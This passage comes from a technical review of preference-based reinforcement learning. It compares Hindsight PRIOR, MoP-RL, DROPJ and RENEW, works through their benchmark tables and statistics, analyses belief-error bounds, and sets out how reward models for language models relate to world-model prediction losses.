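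The symbols in the title are true-or-false descriptions of the state. In the experiment, an agent had to cross an 8-by-8 grid from one corner to the opposite one, and eight symbols indicated whether it was at a particular edge or corner. With error-free simulated labels on eight-step segments, the method learned a suitable reward function from 40 queries, whereas PEBBLE needed 96. A version that used raw observations instead of symbols also reached the goal, but its reward function was less accurate.

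Part of the advantage came from getting the sign of the rewards right. The true reward was negative everywhere except at the goal, but PEBBLE learned positive rewards, which can encourage an agent to delay reaching the goal. When Verma and Metcalf forced the rewards to be negative, both methods found the best route. Their method still recovered the reward function more accurately, at a distance of 0.54 from the true one, compared with 0.82 for PEBBLE. Neither method succeeded with segments of three or five steps. The grid is far simpler than the later benchmarks, and a person has to supply the information that the symbols encode.

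### Results on nine simulated tasks

Verma and Metcalf tested Hindsight PRIOR, which does not use symbols, on six Meta-World tasks and three locomotion tasks, with state observations, error-free simulated teachers and five random seeds. The scores are normalized returns for locomotion and normalized success rates for Meta-World, both averaged over training.

| Task | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF | Meta-Reward-Net | Hindsight PRIOR |
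|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window open | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Door open | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Drawer open | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sweep into | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Button press | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Door unlock | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| **Meta-World average** | **0.56** | **0.53** | **0.56** | **0.55** | **0.66** |
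| Walker-walk | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Cheetah-run | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Quadruped-walk | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| **Locomotion average** | **0.48** | **0.49** | **0.55** | **0.53** | **0.59** |

Hindsight PRIOR has the highest score on all six manipulation tasks, although its lead on button press is only 0.02. Among the locomotion tasks, it leads clearly only on the cheetah. SURF is ahead by 0.06 on the walker, and PEBBLE by 0.01 on the quadruped. Verma and Metcalf write that their method matches or exceeds the baselines on every task. The walker score contradicts this, though SURF's lead there may be due to chance.

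The abstract reports that Hindsight PRIOR recovers 20% more reward on Meta-World and 15% more on locomotion, but it doesn't specify the baseline. These figures match the gains over the average of the four rival methods, which is 0.55 on Meta-World and 0.51 on locomotion. Over the best rival in each group, the gains are about 18% and 7%. "Recovers more reward" means that the agent performs better under the true reward, not that the learned rewards match the true ones step by step.

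The statistical tests are hard to reconcile with the published scores. Verma and Metcalf use a paired t-test, which compares two methods across matched results, and find every gain significant at the 5% level. For the comparison with PEBBLE on Meta-World, they report |t| = 3.92 and p = 0.006. These values imply eight pairs, but the table lists six tasks, and with six pairs p would be about 0.011. On locomotion, they report t = 3.47 and p = 0.008, which imply nine pairs, but the table lists three tasks. With three pairs, p would be about 0.07.

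When the tests are recomputed from the scores in the table, all four gains on Meta-World remain significant, with p-values between about 0.002 and 0.014. None of the locomotion gains remain significant, with p-values from 0.06 against RUNE to 0.64 against SURF. The paper doesn't explain the extra pairs. They may come from other label budgets, since the list of settings includes more than one for each group. If several pairs came from the same task, they would not be independent and the reported p-values would be too small.

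Verma and Metcalf report that Hindsight PRIOR reaches an 80% success rate on Meta-World with as little as half the labels, but this result does not separate label efficiency from faster learning. Labels arrive at regular intervals during training, so an agent that reaches 80% in half the time has received half the labels but has also had half the practice. On door-open, for example, Hindsight PRIOR reached 100% success after about 350,000 steps, compared with about 550,000 for the baseline. Faster learning is useful, but showing that fewer labels are enough would require halving the total label budget and training both agents for the same time, as the REED experiments did with several budgets.

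### Wrong labels

Verma and Metcalf tested the effect of labeling errors by flipping 10%, 20% or 40% of the preference labels on the window-open task. Hindsight PRIOR did better than PEBBLE at every error rate, and with 20% of its labels flipped it did better than PEBBLE with none flipped. The 40% condition is severe because each label then provides only about 0.03 bits of information about the correct answer.

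As with REED, a higher score with label errors doesn't necessarily mean that the errors hurt Hindsight PRIOR less. It already leads PEBBLE by 0.15 on this task with perfect labels, its second-largest lead on Meta-World, and some of that lead could remain when the labels get worse. A test on button press, where the two methods are only 0.04 apart with perfect labels, would be more informative.

The added loss might help because it restricts how the reward can vary within a segment, leaving the network less freedom to fit a wrong label through some accidental detail. However, the loss cannot detect a wrong label. If the error raises the predicted return of a bad segment, the targets assign most of the undeserved credit to the steps with the most attention. Dividing the return equally among steps would also restrict the network, so repeating the experiment with equal shares would show whether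 attention itself protects against wrong labels.

### Control experiments on the division of credit

Verma and Metcalf tested equal shares with correct labels, setting each step's target to G/T, the average reward in the segment. This performed about as well as PEBBLE or slightly better, but clearly worse than Hindsight PRIOR. So Hindsight PRIOR's gains don't come merely from adding a redistribution loss.

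Equal shares are a weak control, though, because the added loss equals the variance of the rewards within the segment and so penalises every difference between steps. Ordinary preference learning already tends towards flat rewards, since each label corrects every step in a segment equally. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plotted a standard network's rewards on a Meta-World box-closing task and found them almost constant within segments, so flattening them further should change little. A stricter control would randomly shuffle the attention weights among the steps. If that did nearly as well as the original weights, the benefit would come from uneven rewards and not from the steps the world model selects.

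Verma and Metcalf also tested changing how strongly the weights differ. They rescaled each segment's weights to run from 0 to 1 and then applied a softmax, which performed about the same as using the original weights. This procedure always makes the largest weight exactly e (about 2.7) times the smallest. They describe it as amplifying the attention, but it does so only when the original ratio is smaller than e. For example, it flattens (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to roughly (0.55, 0.24, 0.20). The experiment therefore suggests that the exact degree of unevenness matters little, but it doesn't show what happens when attention is highly concentrated.

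To test whether knowledge of dynamics alone could explain the gains, Verma and Metcalf replaced the added loss with a bisimulation loss, which gives states similar features if they have similar rewards and futures. It improved slightly on PEBBLE but did not match Hindsight PRIOR. They conclude that dynamics account for part of the gain and credit assignment for the rest. That conclusion is reasonable for this loss but may not hold for dynamics-aware features in general, because bisimulation relies on the reward network's outputs, which may be wrong, and nobody has compared Hindsight PRIOR directly with REED.

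Hindsight PRIOR performed about as well with segments of 200 steps as with segments of 50, so the world model can apparently handle longer clips. Combining Hindsight PRIOR with SURF, which generates additional labels from the reward network's confident predictions, gave better results than SURF or PEBBLE alone but no real improvement over Hindsight PRIOR alone. The two methods may solve some of the same problem, or the task may have left little room for improvement.

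Gao and colleagues separately tested the redistribution loss with a different source of weights. They worked offline, meaning that the agent learned from a fixed dataset, and had one demonstration of each task by an expert agent. A step received a high weight if it closely resembled some step in the demonstration. They used these weights in two ways. One was Hindsight PRIOR's added loss. The other was a weighted sum in the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the return of a segment becomes

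G_w(σ) = Σₜ wₜ r̂(sₜ, aₜ)

and no further loss is necessary. A label then changes the reward of a step in proportion to its weight.

| Average success rate on three Meta-World tasks | 100 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward network, no weights | 35% | 32% |
| Weights in Hindsight PRIOR's added loss | 35% | 36% |
| Weights in the preference formula | 49% | 61% |

The same weights helped much more in the preference formula. Gao and colleagues suggest that the added loss conflicts with the preference loss. The sign problem could cause such a conflict, because a weighted sum lets an important step in a good segment keep a negative reward, whereas the redistribution loss pushes that reward towards a positive target. Results for individual tasks vary widely across the five seeds, and weights from demonstrations may behave differently from attention weights. Still, putting the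 world model's attention into the preference formula would be a natural next experiment.

### What the attention weights measure

In a fully observed environment, the last state and action contain everything needed to predict the next state, so a perfect world model could give them all of its attention. The attention weights would then assign all the credit to the final step of every segment, whatever happened in it. Verma and Metcalf's benchmarks are close to fully observed, because the world model receives the robot's positions and speeds instead of images.

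Trained transformers don't have to use this minimal solution, and Verma and Metcalf examined how theirs behaved. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, when the character jumps from a platform to a rope, the model gives weight to the earlier moment when the character takes off. They also report a significant overlap between the states that matter for prediction and those that matter for the task, in both Atari games and Meta-World. They based these observations on visual inspection of selected examples and didn't quantify the overlap. A single Atari image also hides information such as speed, so earlier images can help the model predict in a way they may not on the robot tasks.

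Recent steps sometimes receive most of the attention. In an example from the game Assault, Robine and colleagues show much of the weight falling on the current action and the last three states. If Hindsight PRIOR's world model behaves similarly, its attention weights partly reflect how close a step is to the end of the segment. This effect partly averages out because PEBBLE cuts segments at arbitrary points, so the same kind of step can appear early in one segment and late in another. A control with fixed weights that decline with distance from the end would show how much of the benefit comes from something other than recency.

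Robine and colleagues also found evidence that attention responds to events. In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, their world model put more weight than usual on past states and rewards when a car hit the player. In Assault, it put a lot of weight on two large rewards. Hindsight PRIOR leaves rewards out of its world model's input, so the model has to detect such events from states and actions alone. This avoids a circular dependence on the learned reward, but removes one of the signals that drew attention to important moments in Robine and colleagues' model.

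Even when attention follows events, averaging it over layers can miss how information moves through the network. Suppose that step 2 takes in information from step 1 in the first layer, and step 3 takes in information from step 2 in the second. Step 1 may then influence the prediction made at step 3, even though step 3 gives it no direct weight. The average used in Hindsight PRIOR would assign step 1 no credit. Robine and colleagues used attention rollout for their own attention maps, which follows such indirect paths through the layers. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* addresses a similar problem for true rewards with a method that assigns reward to the events that explain an outcome.

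In *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026), when one event explains a reward and an earlier event explains that one, credit can pass back to the earlier event. This can continue along the chain without changing the total credit.

A large weight doesn't guarantee a large influence either. The weight multiplies a vector computed from the step, and if that vector is close to zero, the step contributes almost nothing to the prediction. One could measure influence more directly by altering a step, running the world model again and recording how much the prediction changes. This would take more computation, but only for the labelled segments.

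Later work on world models also suggests that attention may need help to focus on the relevant steps. *Learning to Focus* (2025) adds two constraints to a transformer world model, a limited look-back window and a bell-shaped weighting of past positions, to align its attention with the parts of the history that matter for reward. That model predicts rewards as well as states, whereas Hindsight PRIOR's predicts only states, so its training does even less to direct attention to what matters for the task.

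### Whether people care about the same steps

Even if the attention weights perfectly measured how useful each step is for prediction, they could still differ from what a person cares about. When a robot arm swings close to someone's face and then continues as planned, the near miss is alarming but hardly affects later states, so the method would give it little credit or blame. It would give a great deal to a shift in the robot's grip that determines everything that follows, though the viewer may not notice the shift.

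The evidence on human attention supports only part of the argument. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park et al., 2023) cites research showing that remarkable moments strongly affect people's judgements, and an eye-tracking study in which video game players took longer and moved their eyes more at states that could lead to a large reward or penalty. Both findings suggest that some steps matter more than others. But the players paid more attention when the stakes were high, and a step can be useful for prediction even when little is at stake.

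The benchmark results also cannot show that the method matches human attention, because the simulated teacher counts every step equally, without overlooking any or giving extra weight to memorable ones. Hindsight PRIOR's gains must therefore have another cause. The steps that are useful for prediction may also tend to have high true rewards, or uneven targets may help the network learn. Comparing the learned and true rewards step by step would help distinguish these explanations. *PRIMT* (2025), a preference-learning method that uses foundation models, includes a comparison of this kind and finds that its rewards follow progress on the task more closely than its baseline's do.

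An alternative is to learn the importance of each step from the preference labels. Kim and colleagues train a transformer that outputs a reward and a weight for each step, and fit the weighted sum of the rewards to the labels, so the weights reflect whatever helps explain the teacher's choices. With human labels on four maze tasks for a simulated four-legged robot, agents trained this way scored 49 on average, compared with 20 for agents trained with a standard reward network and 59 for agents trained with the true reward. On four manipulation datasets, the difference was small (75 against 73).

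Preference Transformer has the disadvantage of learning its weights from the same scarce labels as the rewards. In experiments by Gao and colleagues with 100 simulated labels, it averaged a 34% success rate across eight Meta-World tasks, compared with 45% for a standard network. With 200 labels, the averages were 39% and 42%. A world model can learn its weights from all of the agent's experience, which helps when labels are scarce, but those weights don't take the teacher's opinion into account. One could combine the two methods by starting with the world model's attention and using the labels to adjust it.

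*Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) models preferences with rewards that depend on both the current step and the future outcome of the segment. To obtain a reward for a single step, it averages over the outcomes that could follow, using a model trained on unlabelled data. The method therefore learns which outcomes are good from the preference labels and how likely a step is to lead to them from the unlabelled data. It does not assume that a step matters to people because it is useful for prediction.

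Gao and colleagues also collected 200 labels from experienced human annotators on each of two tasks. Their weighted preference formula reached success rates of 56% on closing a box and 70% on sweeping an object into a hole, compared with 19% and 39% for Preference Transformer. They attribute the difference to people judging segments by a few key states. The result fits that explanation, but their method also had an expert demonstration that Preference Transformer lacked, and they did not test a standard network without the weighting on these labels.

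None of these experiments compares a world model's attention with the steps people used to make their judgements. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that different people may consider different states important, and leave the comparison to future work. The comparison would not require training an agent. Annotators could mark the moment that decided each choice, or an eye tracker could record where they looked. Researchers could then check whether the world model gives those moments more weight than a simple rule that favours the end of the clip does.

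## Learning rewards inside a learned world model

Hindsight PRIOR uses its world model only to estimate each step's share of the credit. A reward network can use such a model much more fully, by taking the model's internal state as input or by learning from comparisons of behaviour simulated by the model. The reward then depends much more directly on what the model has learned about dynamics, and on the model's errors.

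### From recorded experience to imagined segments

The methods differ in detail but go through the same five stages.

1. **Fit the world model.** Researchers train it on recorded transitions, without rewards or labels.
2. **Imagine segments.** From a starting state, the model predicts the result of one action, then the result of the next action from that predicted state, and so on.
3. **Query a teacher.** The teacher compares two imagined segments. A human teacher needs to see them as video clips, so the model must be able to turn its predictions back into pictures.
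4. **Fit the reward.** The reward network learns from the labels with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
5. **Choose actions.** A planner searches the model for actions with a high predicted return, or a policy trains on imagined experience.

The two methods described next use model predictive control for the last stage. The planner simulates many action sequences, adds up the predicted rewards of each, and carries out only the first action or first few actions of the best one. It then plans again from the state that actually follows.

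In PEBBLE, the agent has to carry out every segment that the teacher judges. With a world model, the teacher can judge a simulated crash without risking damage to a robot.

If the reward depends only on the states in a segment, the teacher's label is valid even if the real environment would never connect those states in that way. Unrealistic segments become a problem when the reward network has to infer an action's consequences. In the earlier example, an action topples the robot one time in five, so its average reward is −0.2. If the world model predicts a fall only one time in ten, the network will learn a reward of −0.1 from the imagined segments.

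### MoP-RL and the cost of fitting the model

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* with a method called MoP-RL. In the 2022 version of the study, they claimed three benefits: far fewer interactions with the environment, varied segments to compare as a by-product of planning, and a way to pre-train the reward on demonstrations without further interaction.

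The by-product comes from how the planner searches. It samples random action sequences, scores them in the model, and draws the next set from a distribution fitted to the best ones. After several rounds, the sequences converge on behaviour that the current reward network scores highly. MoP-RL keeps some sequences from every round and queries the teacher on the pairs expected to reveal most about the reward. The teacher therefore sees both poor behaviour and behaviour that the network currently scores highly, so errors in the learned reward are found quickly.

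To pre-train the reward, Liu and colleagues first train a policy to imitate a few imperfect demonstrations. They run this policy inside the world model with different amounts of random action, and label the less random behaviour as better. This method needs no human labels, but it relies on the assumption that randomness makes behaviour worse.

All comparisons with PEBBLE used a simulated teacher that made no mistakes and skipped pairs with nearly equal rewards. The table separates the episodes each method ran before reward learning from those it ran afterwards. Before reward learning, PEBBLE explores and MoP-RL collects data for its world model.

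| Task and number of labels | Method | Episodes before | Episodes after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, coordinates (60) | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
| | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% |
| | MoP-RL, 2 demonstrations | 1,000 | 18 | 100% |
| Maze, images (1,000) | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% |
| | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% |
| | MoP-RL, 10 demonstrations | 2,000 | 800 | 69% |
| Robot scratching an itch (80) | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | −46.1 reward |
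| | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | −26.9 |

The claim of fewer interactions holds only for the second phase. In total, MoP-RL used 1,030 episodes on the maze with coordinates, while PEBBLE needed 350 for the same result. On the scratching task, MoP-RL used ten times as many episodes as PEBBLE but achieved a better reward. It used fewer in total only on the maze with images, where PEBBLE failed completely. Liu and colleagues had to adapt PEBBLE to images, which may partly explain the failure. The samples are small, with 16 test episodes per maze result and four for scratching.

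Liu and colleagues respond that one world model can serve many users with different preferences. If both methods reuse their first phase, the maze with coordinates takes 1,000 + 30n episodes for n users with MoP-RL and 150 + 200n with PEBBLE. The totals are equal at five users, and MoP-RL needs fewer episodes from the sixth. On the scratching task, the totals are equal at about 26 users. The argument is reasonable for a household robot sold in large numbers, but the experiments did not include multiple users.

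The claim of greater safety needs a similar qualification. On every task except the maze with coordinates, the agent gathers data for the world model by seeking out unfamiliar states in the environment itself. On a physical robot, this exploration could be the most dangerous part of the procedure.

MoP-RL also learned to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip after 5,000 episodes of data collection. Liu and colleagues don't compare it with PEBBLE on this task.

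### Driving inside the model

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) used human teachers instead of a program in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. Their method, DROPJ, also gives the reward network access to the world model's internal state. They tested it on a top-down driving game in which the car should follow a winding road and stay off the grass.

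An encoder compresses each image to 32 numbers, z. A recurrent network keeps a memory of 256 numbers, h, and predicts the next z. The reward network computes r̂([h, z], a) from both vectors and the action. The memory can include information that a single image lacks, such as the car's speed.

The researchers recorded 600 episodes of 1,000 steps to fit the model, mostly careful driving with some deliberate errors. A user then spent about five minutes driving ten episodes inside the model with the arrow keys, deliberately visiting the grass as well. The program cut pairs of 20-step clips from these imagined episodes, and the user answered 500 queries in about 66 minutes.

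Each query asks the user for a preference between two clips and a reason for it. The user first marks each clip as safe or unsafe. If only one is safe, it wins and gets a label of 1. If both are unsafe, the label is 0.5. If both are safe, the user picks the better one, which gets a label of 0.75.

The cross-entropy loss for a pair is lowest when the predicted probability equals the label. For a label of 0.75, this happens when the predicted returns differ by log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. For a label of 1, no finite difference minimizes the loss, so training keeps pushing the two returns apart. The network therefore learns a moderate reward for driving well and a penalty for grass that is as large as the data and the network allow.

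Without the safety questions, a user would usually still prefer the clip on the road, with a label of 1. The questions mainly reduce the labels for pairs in which both clips are safe, so the extra safety comes mainly from giving those pairs less weight. Kazantzidis and colleagues note that setting both labels to 1 makes DROPJ effectively equivalent to ordinary preferences with an "equal" option.

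DROPJ left the road significantly less often than either version with plain preferences (p = 0.004 and 0.02), but it earned a significantly lower return than the version with an "equal" option (p = 0.006) because the car slowed down for turns. These tests compare ten episodes driven by the best model of each kind, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

For comparison, an agent that trained in the real game with the true reward reached a return of about 2,800, after roughly 50,000 steps on the grass. When a second person relabelled the DROPJ queries, the resulting agent reached a return of 2,086 without touching the grass. Kazantzidis and colleagues describe training inside the model as completely safe. This is true of reward learning, but the world model also needs recordings of unsafe driving, which they assume are already available or can be produced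 under controlled conditions.

Having a person drive also saved time. ReQueST, an earlier method, generates informative segments by numerical optimisation and collects a label for each step. Generating one 50-step segment took over three minutes, so the 75 segments used for its best model required about four hours of waiting, compared with five minutes of driving. With the same type of labels, the human-driven segments also gave a higher return, although the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.06).

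In a harder version of the game with potholes and other cars, users could give each hazard its own label value. Lowering the value for potholes from 1 to 0.95 kept the car almost entirely off the grass, but the car hit potholes more often. When the researchers gave less weight to collisions with other cars, these collisions sometimes pushed the agent's car into potholes.

### Signs of model error in the driving experiments

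When the world model was trained on 25 recorded episodes instead of 600, it could barely reproduce turns, yet DROPJ's return and time on the grass became only slightly worse. With ten episodes, the car could hardly drive. Frequent replanning probably explains some of DROPJ's tolerance for the weaker model, because each plan starts from a real image and errors can accumulate only over a short horizon. A policy trained entirely inside the world model would not get this correction from real images.

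Some clips contained hallucinations (visible errors such as distorted scenery), and annotators could skip them. Both annotators skipped 172 of the 600 queries, either because of hallucinations or because the clips were ambiguous. Model errors therefore took up labelling time even when they did not produce wrong labels.

The learned reward also had errors. Changing the colour of the road or the grass alone did little harm, but changing both greatly reduced performance. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that the reward network had learned to associate grey with road and green with grass.

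Wrong labels did more damage when they concerned safety. Randomly changing 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips affected DROPJ less than it affected plain preferences, because those answers can move a label only between 0.25 and 0.75. When at least one clip was unsafe, wrong answers made all the methods fail. DROPJ kept some of its advantage on grass with up to 10% of these labels wrong, but lost it above 15%.

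### When the model misjudges a hidden state

DROPJ has to use its memory to infer whatever the image does not show. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) analyse how errors in this kind of inference affect the learned reward. They consider an environment with finitely many hidden states, which the learner sees only through noisy observations.

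The learner therefore maintains a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. To update the belief, it first uses the transition model to predict the next state, then uses the observation model to give more weight to states that make the new observation likely. Errors in either model add new error to the belief at every update, and error from the previous belief carries over.

Whether these errors build up depends on two overlap measures, known as Dobrushin coefficients. Let P(x | s, a) be the probability of moving from state s to state x after action a, and Φ(o | s) the probability of observing o in state s. Then

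κ_P = the minimum over s, s′ and a of Σₓ min{P(x | s, a), P(x | s′, a)}

κ_Φ = the minimum over s and s′ of Σₒ min{Φ(o | s), Φ(o | s′)}

Both minimums also cover every parameter value the analysis allows for the learned model. If one state leads to outcomes A and B with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and another with 0.2 and 0.8, their overlap is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. κ_P is 1 when the next state does not depend on the current one, and 0 when some pair of states can never lead to the same next state under some action. κ_Φ measures how hard it is to tell states apart from a single observation.

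The stability condition is

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

When it holds, Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the expected belief error after t steps is at most

c (1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α)

where c bounds the fresh error per step and grows in proportion to the errors in the model's parameters.

With κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, α is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. The bound is c after one step, 1.5c after two and 1.75c after three, and it never exceeds 2c. With κ_P = 0.6 and κ_Φ = 0.2, α is 0.4 × 3.4 = 1.36, and the condition fails. The bound is then about 57c after ten steps. If c is 0.02, that is more than 1, the largest possible difference between two beliefs, so the bound is uninformative.

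A larger κ_Φ means less informative observations, but it makes the condition easier to satisfy because a very informative observation can magnify a small error in the belief when the learner reweights the states. With κ_P at 0.6, the condition requires κ_Φ to be above 0.5. If κ_P is at least 0.75, it holds for any positive κ_Φ.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a deterministic environment where some action takes two states to different next states, κ_P is 0 and α is at least 1. This is true even if the environment is fully observed, so that the learner knows the state and has no belief error. Simulated robots are mostly deterministic or close to it, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the benchmarks behind most of the evidence on dynamics-aware rewards. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too conservative for nearly deterministic systems.

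### What more labels cannot remove

A belief error changes the features used to train the reward network, and the changes add up over a segment. Suppose a robot can't observe directly whether it is holding an object, and the true reward is 1 for each step it holds the object. At every step of a 50-step segment, the correct probability that it is holding the object is 0.9, but the learned model estimates 0.8. The expected return is 45, but the learner computes 40.

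If the other segment in the comparison has the same error, the errors cancel. If it has none, the difference in return is wrong by 5. For two equally good segments, the Bradley-Terry model would then give one a 99% probability of being preferred, when the correct probability is 50%. Training would adjust the reward to fit labels that it would already fit with the correct features.

Zolnouri and Cayci bound the resulting error for a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Leaving out logarithmic factors, and with the regularisation they recommend, the bound has the form

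error in the reward weights ≤ A/√N + C√ε

where N is the number of labels and ε bounds the average belief error over a segment. A and C depend on the segment length and the size of the rewards, and A also depends on the number of features.

More labels reduce only the first term. If A is 10 and C√ε is 0.5, the bound is 1.5 with 100 labels, 0.6 with 10,000 and 0.51 with a million. Halving the second term requires cutting ε to a quarter of its value, which takes a better world model or another way to infer the state. The second term also grows very slowly with N, because the belief error has to stay small on every labelled segment.

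This is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that an error of this size must remain. In a synthetic test, Zolnouri and Cayci set the belief error to chosen levels between 0.05 and 0.30 and used 10 to 50,000 comparisons. More comparisons reduced the reward error, and for a given number of comparisons, a larger belief error generally increased it. They added the belief errors directly, without learning a world model, so the test covers only the step from belief error to reward error.

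The constants also limit the bound's practical use, because they grow exponentially with the largest possible return of a segment. The synthetic test used ten steps with rewards of at most 0.1. For 50 steps with rewards of up to 1, the bound contains a factor of about e¹⁰⁰. The bound is more useful for showing what each error depends on than for choosing how many labels to collect.

The analysis is also limited to comparing correct and incorrect beliefs on the same recorded history. It does not cover an agent that reaches states outside that history by acting on its learned reward and world model.

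### How a policy exploits the model's errors

An agent that optimises its behaviour in a world model also exploits the model's errors. If the model wrongly predicts that the agent can pass through a wall, a planner looking for the shortest route will plan a route through the wall. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) defines model exploitation as finding transitions that the model predicts wrongly and using them to obtain high predicted returns that the real environment does not provide.

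This can happen even if the model's errors have no systematic bias. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 action sequences that are all equally good, and the errors in their predicted returns are independent and normally distributed. The predicted return of the sequence it chooses will exceed the true return by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. A learned reward adds a second source of error that the planner can exploit. Longer plans make the problem worse because they take the model further from any real observation.

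Task preferences can reinforce the problem. In an example from Bhamidipaty and colleagues, one imagined path reaches the goal of a maze in three steps by cutting through a wall, while another takes seven steps along the corridors. A teacher asked which path does the task better may reasonably choose the first because it reaches the goal sooner. But this choice gives the impossible path a higher reward, and the planner will then propose more paths like it.

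The usual response is to keep the agent close to familiar experience. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe two methods that do this. MOPO lowers the predicted return wherever several copies of the model disagree, and MOReL stops imagined episodes when the uncertainty becomes too high. Both also prevent the agent from finding good behaviour elsewhere. Collecting more data in the uncertain regions would avoid this limitation, but it can be expensive or dangerous.

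### Using preferences to correct the world model

In RENEW, the teacher judges the world model instead. The teacher sees two imagined transitions and chooses the more physically realistic one, regardless of the task. Bhamidipaty and colleagues argue that people can easily spot gross errors, such as objects that vanish or pass through walls, even when they could not demonstrate the correct behaviour.

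The loss is the familiar one with a different score. In place of the predicted return, each segment's score is its log-likelihood under the world model, the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives to its transitions:

ℓ(σ) = Σₜ log P̂(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

All the experiments used single transitions, for which the Bradley-Terry probability reduces to one transition's probability divided by the sum of both. Suppose the agent walks into a wall, and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to passing through it and 0.2 to staying in place. The predicted chance that the teacher prefers staying in place is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, so the loss is 1.39. Training lowers the loss by making staying in place more likely relative to passing through.

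One such label reveals little about the model's other predictions. A model that assigns probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01 to the two outcomes being compared picks the correct one with 90% confidence, even though it assigns 90% of the total probability to other outcomes. Learning dynamics this way therefore takes many comparisons. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models from scratch on small grid puzzles, they needed about a million labels to match or beat models trained on 1,000 observed transitions. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the errors were 0.018 and 0.020. On a 5×5 sliding-tile puzzle, the preference-trained model had an error of 0.01, compared with 0.66 for the supervised model, so fewer labels might have been enough to match the supervised model there.

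Christiano and colleagues measured three to five seconds per comparison, and at that rate a million labels would take 830 to 1,400 hours. The simulated teacher also chose whichever transition was closer to the true next state, and anyone with access to that state could train a model on it directly.

Repairing an existing model is more practical. RENEW trains several copies of the model and collects labels for transitions from the states where the copies disagree most. After each round of training, it measures the disagreement again. The next table shows the percentage of maze transitions that the model predicted correctly before and after training on 1,600 labels.

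| Maze size | Before repair | Random queries | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10×10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15×15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20×20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

Random queries do nearly as well on the larger mazes, so most of the improvement there comes from having labels at all. At the same speed as before, 1,600 comparisons would take a person about two hours. But each copy of the original model had trained on only 500 transitions, and a separate model learned the 10×10 maze almost perfectly from 1,000. Where observing a few hundred more transitions is safe, it may be easier than asking for comparisons.

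Choosing queries by disagreement can also keep the model from getting worse at what it already predicts well. On Sokoban, 100,000 labels on random queries raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026. On two simple control tasks with continuous states, the result depended on how many training updates the 100,000 labels were spread over. With about 1,560 updates, random queries did better on both tasks. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that disagreement between copies is a less reliable sign of error when states are continuous. With 223 updates, RENEW had the lower average error on both tasks. On MountainCar, it kept the error at its starting level of 0.016, while random queries raised it to 0.031. The results for random queries varied widely between runs, however.

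The experiments don't yet show that RENEW reduces exploitation, because the researchers measured prediction errors and uncertainty without training a policy in the repaired models. A direct test would train one policy in the original model and one in the repaired model, then compare each policy's predicted return with its actual return in the real environment. The test should also involve human teachers, who may immediately recognise an error like an agent walking through a wall but miss a slightly wrong friction estimate that a planner could still exploit.

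## Prediction losses in reward models for language models and agents

Developers also use human comparisons to train chatbots and other systems that produce text. The reward network, called a reward model in this field, is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one score for the whole response. It learns from the same Bradley-Terry loss, with the difference between two scores in place of the difference in predicted return. Several groups have added a loss that resembles REED's but trains the model to predict text rather than the result of an action.

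### What counts as a transition in text

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The state and action therefore fully determine the next state.

The log-probability of an episode, given its first state, shows what this leaves to learn:

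log P(episode) = Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + Σₜ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here π is the policy that produced the episode. The second sum describes the dynamics, which REED's features are meant to capture. In text, every term in that sum is log 1, which is zero. The usual next-token loss is the negative of the first sum, so it trains the model to predict which tokens the writer was likely to choose. The closest equivalent for a robot would be imitating recorded actions.

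Some uncertainty about the future remains in text, but it comes from the policy writing the response. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, points out that the expected final score of a half-written response depends on the policy that will finish it. Predicting text can also teach a model about the physical world, because people write about things like what happens when a glass falls. A pretrained model has already learned this from far more text than a preference dataset contains.

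Agents that browse the web or use tools do face unknown dynamics. Clicking a link causes a real transition to a new page, so the second sum is no longer zero. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction between predicting how text continues and predicting what an action will change.

### Keeping the language head

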